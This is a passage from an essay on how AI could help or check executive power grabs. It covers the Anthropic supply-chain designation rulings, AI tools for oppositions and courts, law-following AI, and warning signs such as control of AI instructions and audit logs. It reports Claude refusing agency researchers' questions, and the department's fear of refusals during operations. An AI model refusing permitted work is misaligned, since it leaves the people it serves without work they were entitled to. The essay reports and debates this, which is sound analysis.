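| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
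| Law | A section of the military code (Title 10) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the department acted, according to the court | Retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful, permanent injunction | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

The California judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the Washington court held that the second law was broader and required no hostile intent. It did not reject the California judge's reading of the first law. It also found that the department had skipped procedures the second law requires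 before a designation, but treated this as a harmless error.

The department had reason to fear that people could die if a model refused during active operations. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would violate its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It is also fair to ask why an unelected private company should decide what an elected government's army may do.

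However, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version of Claude after it was deployed. The department could also have bought from another supplier, but the designation went further and stopped other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that the ruling may turn a power associated with hostile or compromised suppliers into one the government can use against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

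This ruling expands what the executive can do, but the expansion is limited because the ruling concerns contracts, Anthropic can still sell to everyone else, and the injunction against the other designation remains in force.

In the Washington case, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed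 pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation remains in force.

Even if Anthropic wins, a supplier's terms are a weak check, because the supplier can change them and a competitor can offer looser ones. Some models are released openly, so their developers cannot refuse a user. Meta, for example, could not have stopped the Department of Government Efficiency from using Llama on federal employees.

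### AI in the hands of courts and oppositions

Auditors, journalists and opposition parties can use openly available models too. Checks often fail because the people who run them lack time. Hungary's opposition had to read hundreds of new laws in Fidesz's first term, and the public later had five days to comment on Tisza's 17th Amendment. Software that compares a bill with existing law overnight would help a small party's staff more than a ministry with hundreds of lawyers.

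O'Keefe and colleagues suggest other uses, mostly as questions for research. An auditing system might inspect the government's AI without revealing secrets, and a whistleblower might use AI to pass on information anonymously. Government AI systems could send regular reports to parliamentary committees or comply automatically with court orders. O'Keefe and colleagues also think courts may need to gain AI capabilities faster than the executive, which has more tasks to automate and a single head. Congress has hundreds of members and two parties, so it finds it harder to decide what it wants from any tool.

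These uses help institutions that lack the capacity to check the executive, but not those that lack permission to act, and they don't make a packed court independent. Software is good at tasks like collecting tally sheets, as Venezuela's opposition did in 2024, but the country's supreme tribunal endorsed Maduro's claim to victory anyway.

The same problem affects most legal remedies. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress require agencies to get its authorisation before deploying powerful systems, and that an inspector general oversee them. He concedes that a president can veto the law and that agencies can capture their inspectors. A rule that a human must approve each decision can also fail if that person approves everything without review.

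### Systems that obey the law

One proposal, which researchers call law-following AI, is to design systems that refuse unlawful instructions even from the person in charge, as an official might on legal grounds. Had such a system processed Trump's foreign-aid payments, it might have refused to withhold money that Congress had approved. Rozenshtein points out that nobody yet knows how to train a model to do this reliably, because "following the law" often requires judging what the law means.

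Law-following AI would protect better against a self-coup than against executive aggrandizement. In a self-coup, the system would have a clear rule to apply, but an aggrandizing leader changes the rule first. A law-following system would have retired Hungary's judges at 62 and accepted Nayib Bukele's second term in El Salvador, because by then Hungary's constitution allowed the first and the judges interpreting El Salvador's constitution allowed the second.

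Human officials in both countries mostly did the same, so the system would have been no worse. But some people refuse a lawful order, or at least delay carrying it out, because they can see where it leads. A system that checks only whether an order is lawful can't do either, and it would rely on the authorities that the leader had captured to decide what is lawful. In the United States, the justice department's own Office of Legal Counsel often settles such questions within the executive. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether that office needs reform so that it can't use biased opinions to approve harmful uses of AI.

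### Signs to watch for

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's role in legislation, courts and security forces, as well as the complexity of the laws themselves. Those measures suit their long-term forecast, but for executive aggrandizement it is more useful to know who controls an AI system than how much the system does. Outsiders can often learn who controls it from a budget, a contract or an organisation chart.

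A tax agency that sets the instructions for its own AI system under published rules keeps roughly the independence it had. If the prime minister's office can change those instructions without telling the agency's head, the agency has lost some independence even though the laws governing it haven't changed. The danger is greater when the same office gains access to several agencies' systems, because it can then combine a critic's tax, health and travel records.

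An AI system's log records who gave it instructions, what they were and what the system did. Logs can replace some of the evidence that officials used to supply by talking, but only if the executive can't edit or delete them and parliament and auditors can read them without its permission. The auditors must also be independent. In Hungary, logs would have gone to a State Audit Office headed by a former Fidesz member of parliament.

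When a government automates its work, which posts it cuts matters more than how many, because some officials can refuse to approve what the executive wants. A smaller staff is ambiguous, since a government may automate clerical work for ordinary reasons. Suppose a police force automates its paperwork but still needs an officer, protected from dismissal, to sign each surveillance request. Most of the check survives. If the force instead keeps its clerks and lets software approve the requests, it has removed the officer who could refuse them, even though it employs more people than in the first case.

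If a supplier sets limits on what it will do for the government, moving the contract elsewhere is normal procurement. But if the government penalises the company for those limits, or bars others from dealing with it, every remaining supplier learns that it could be punished for refusing too.
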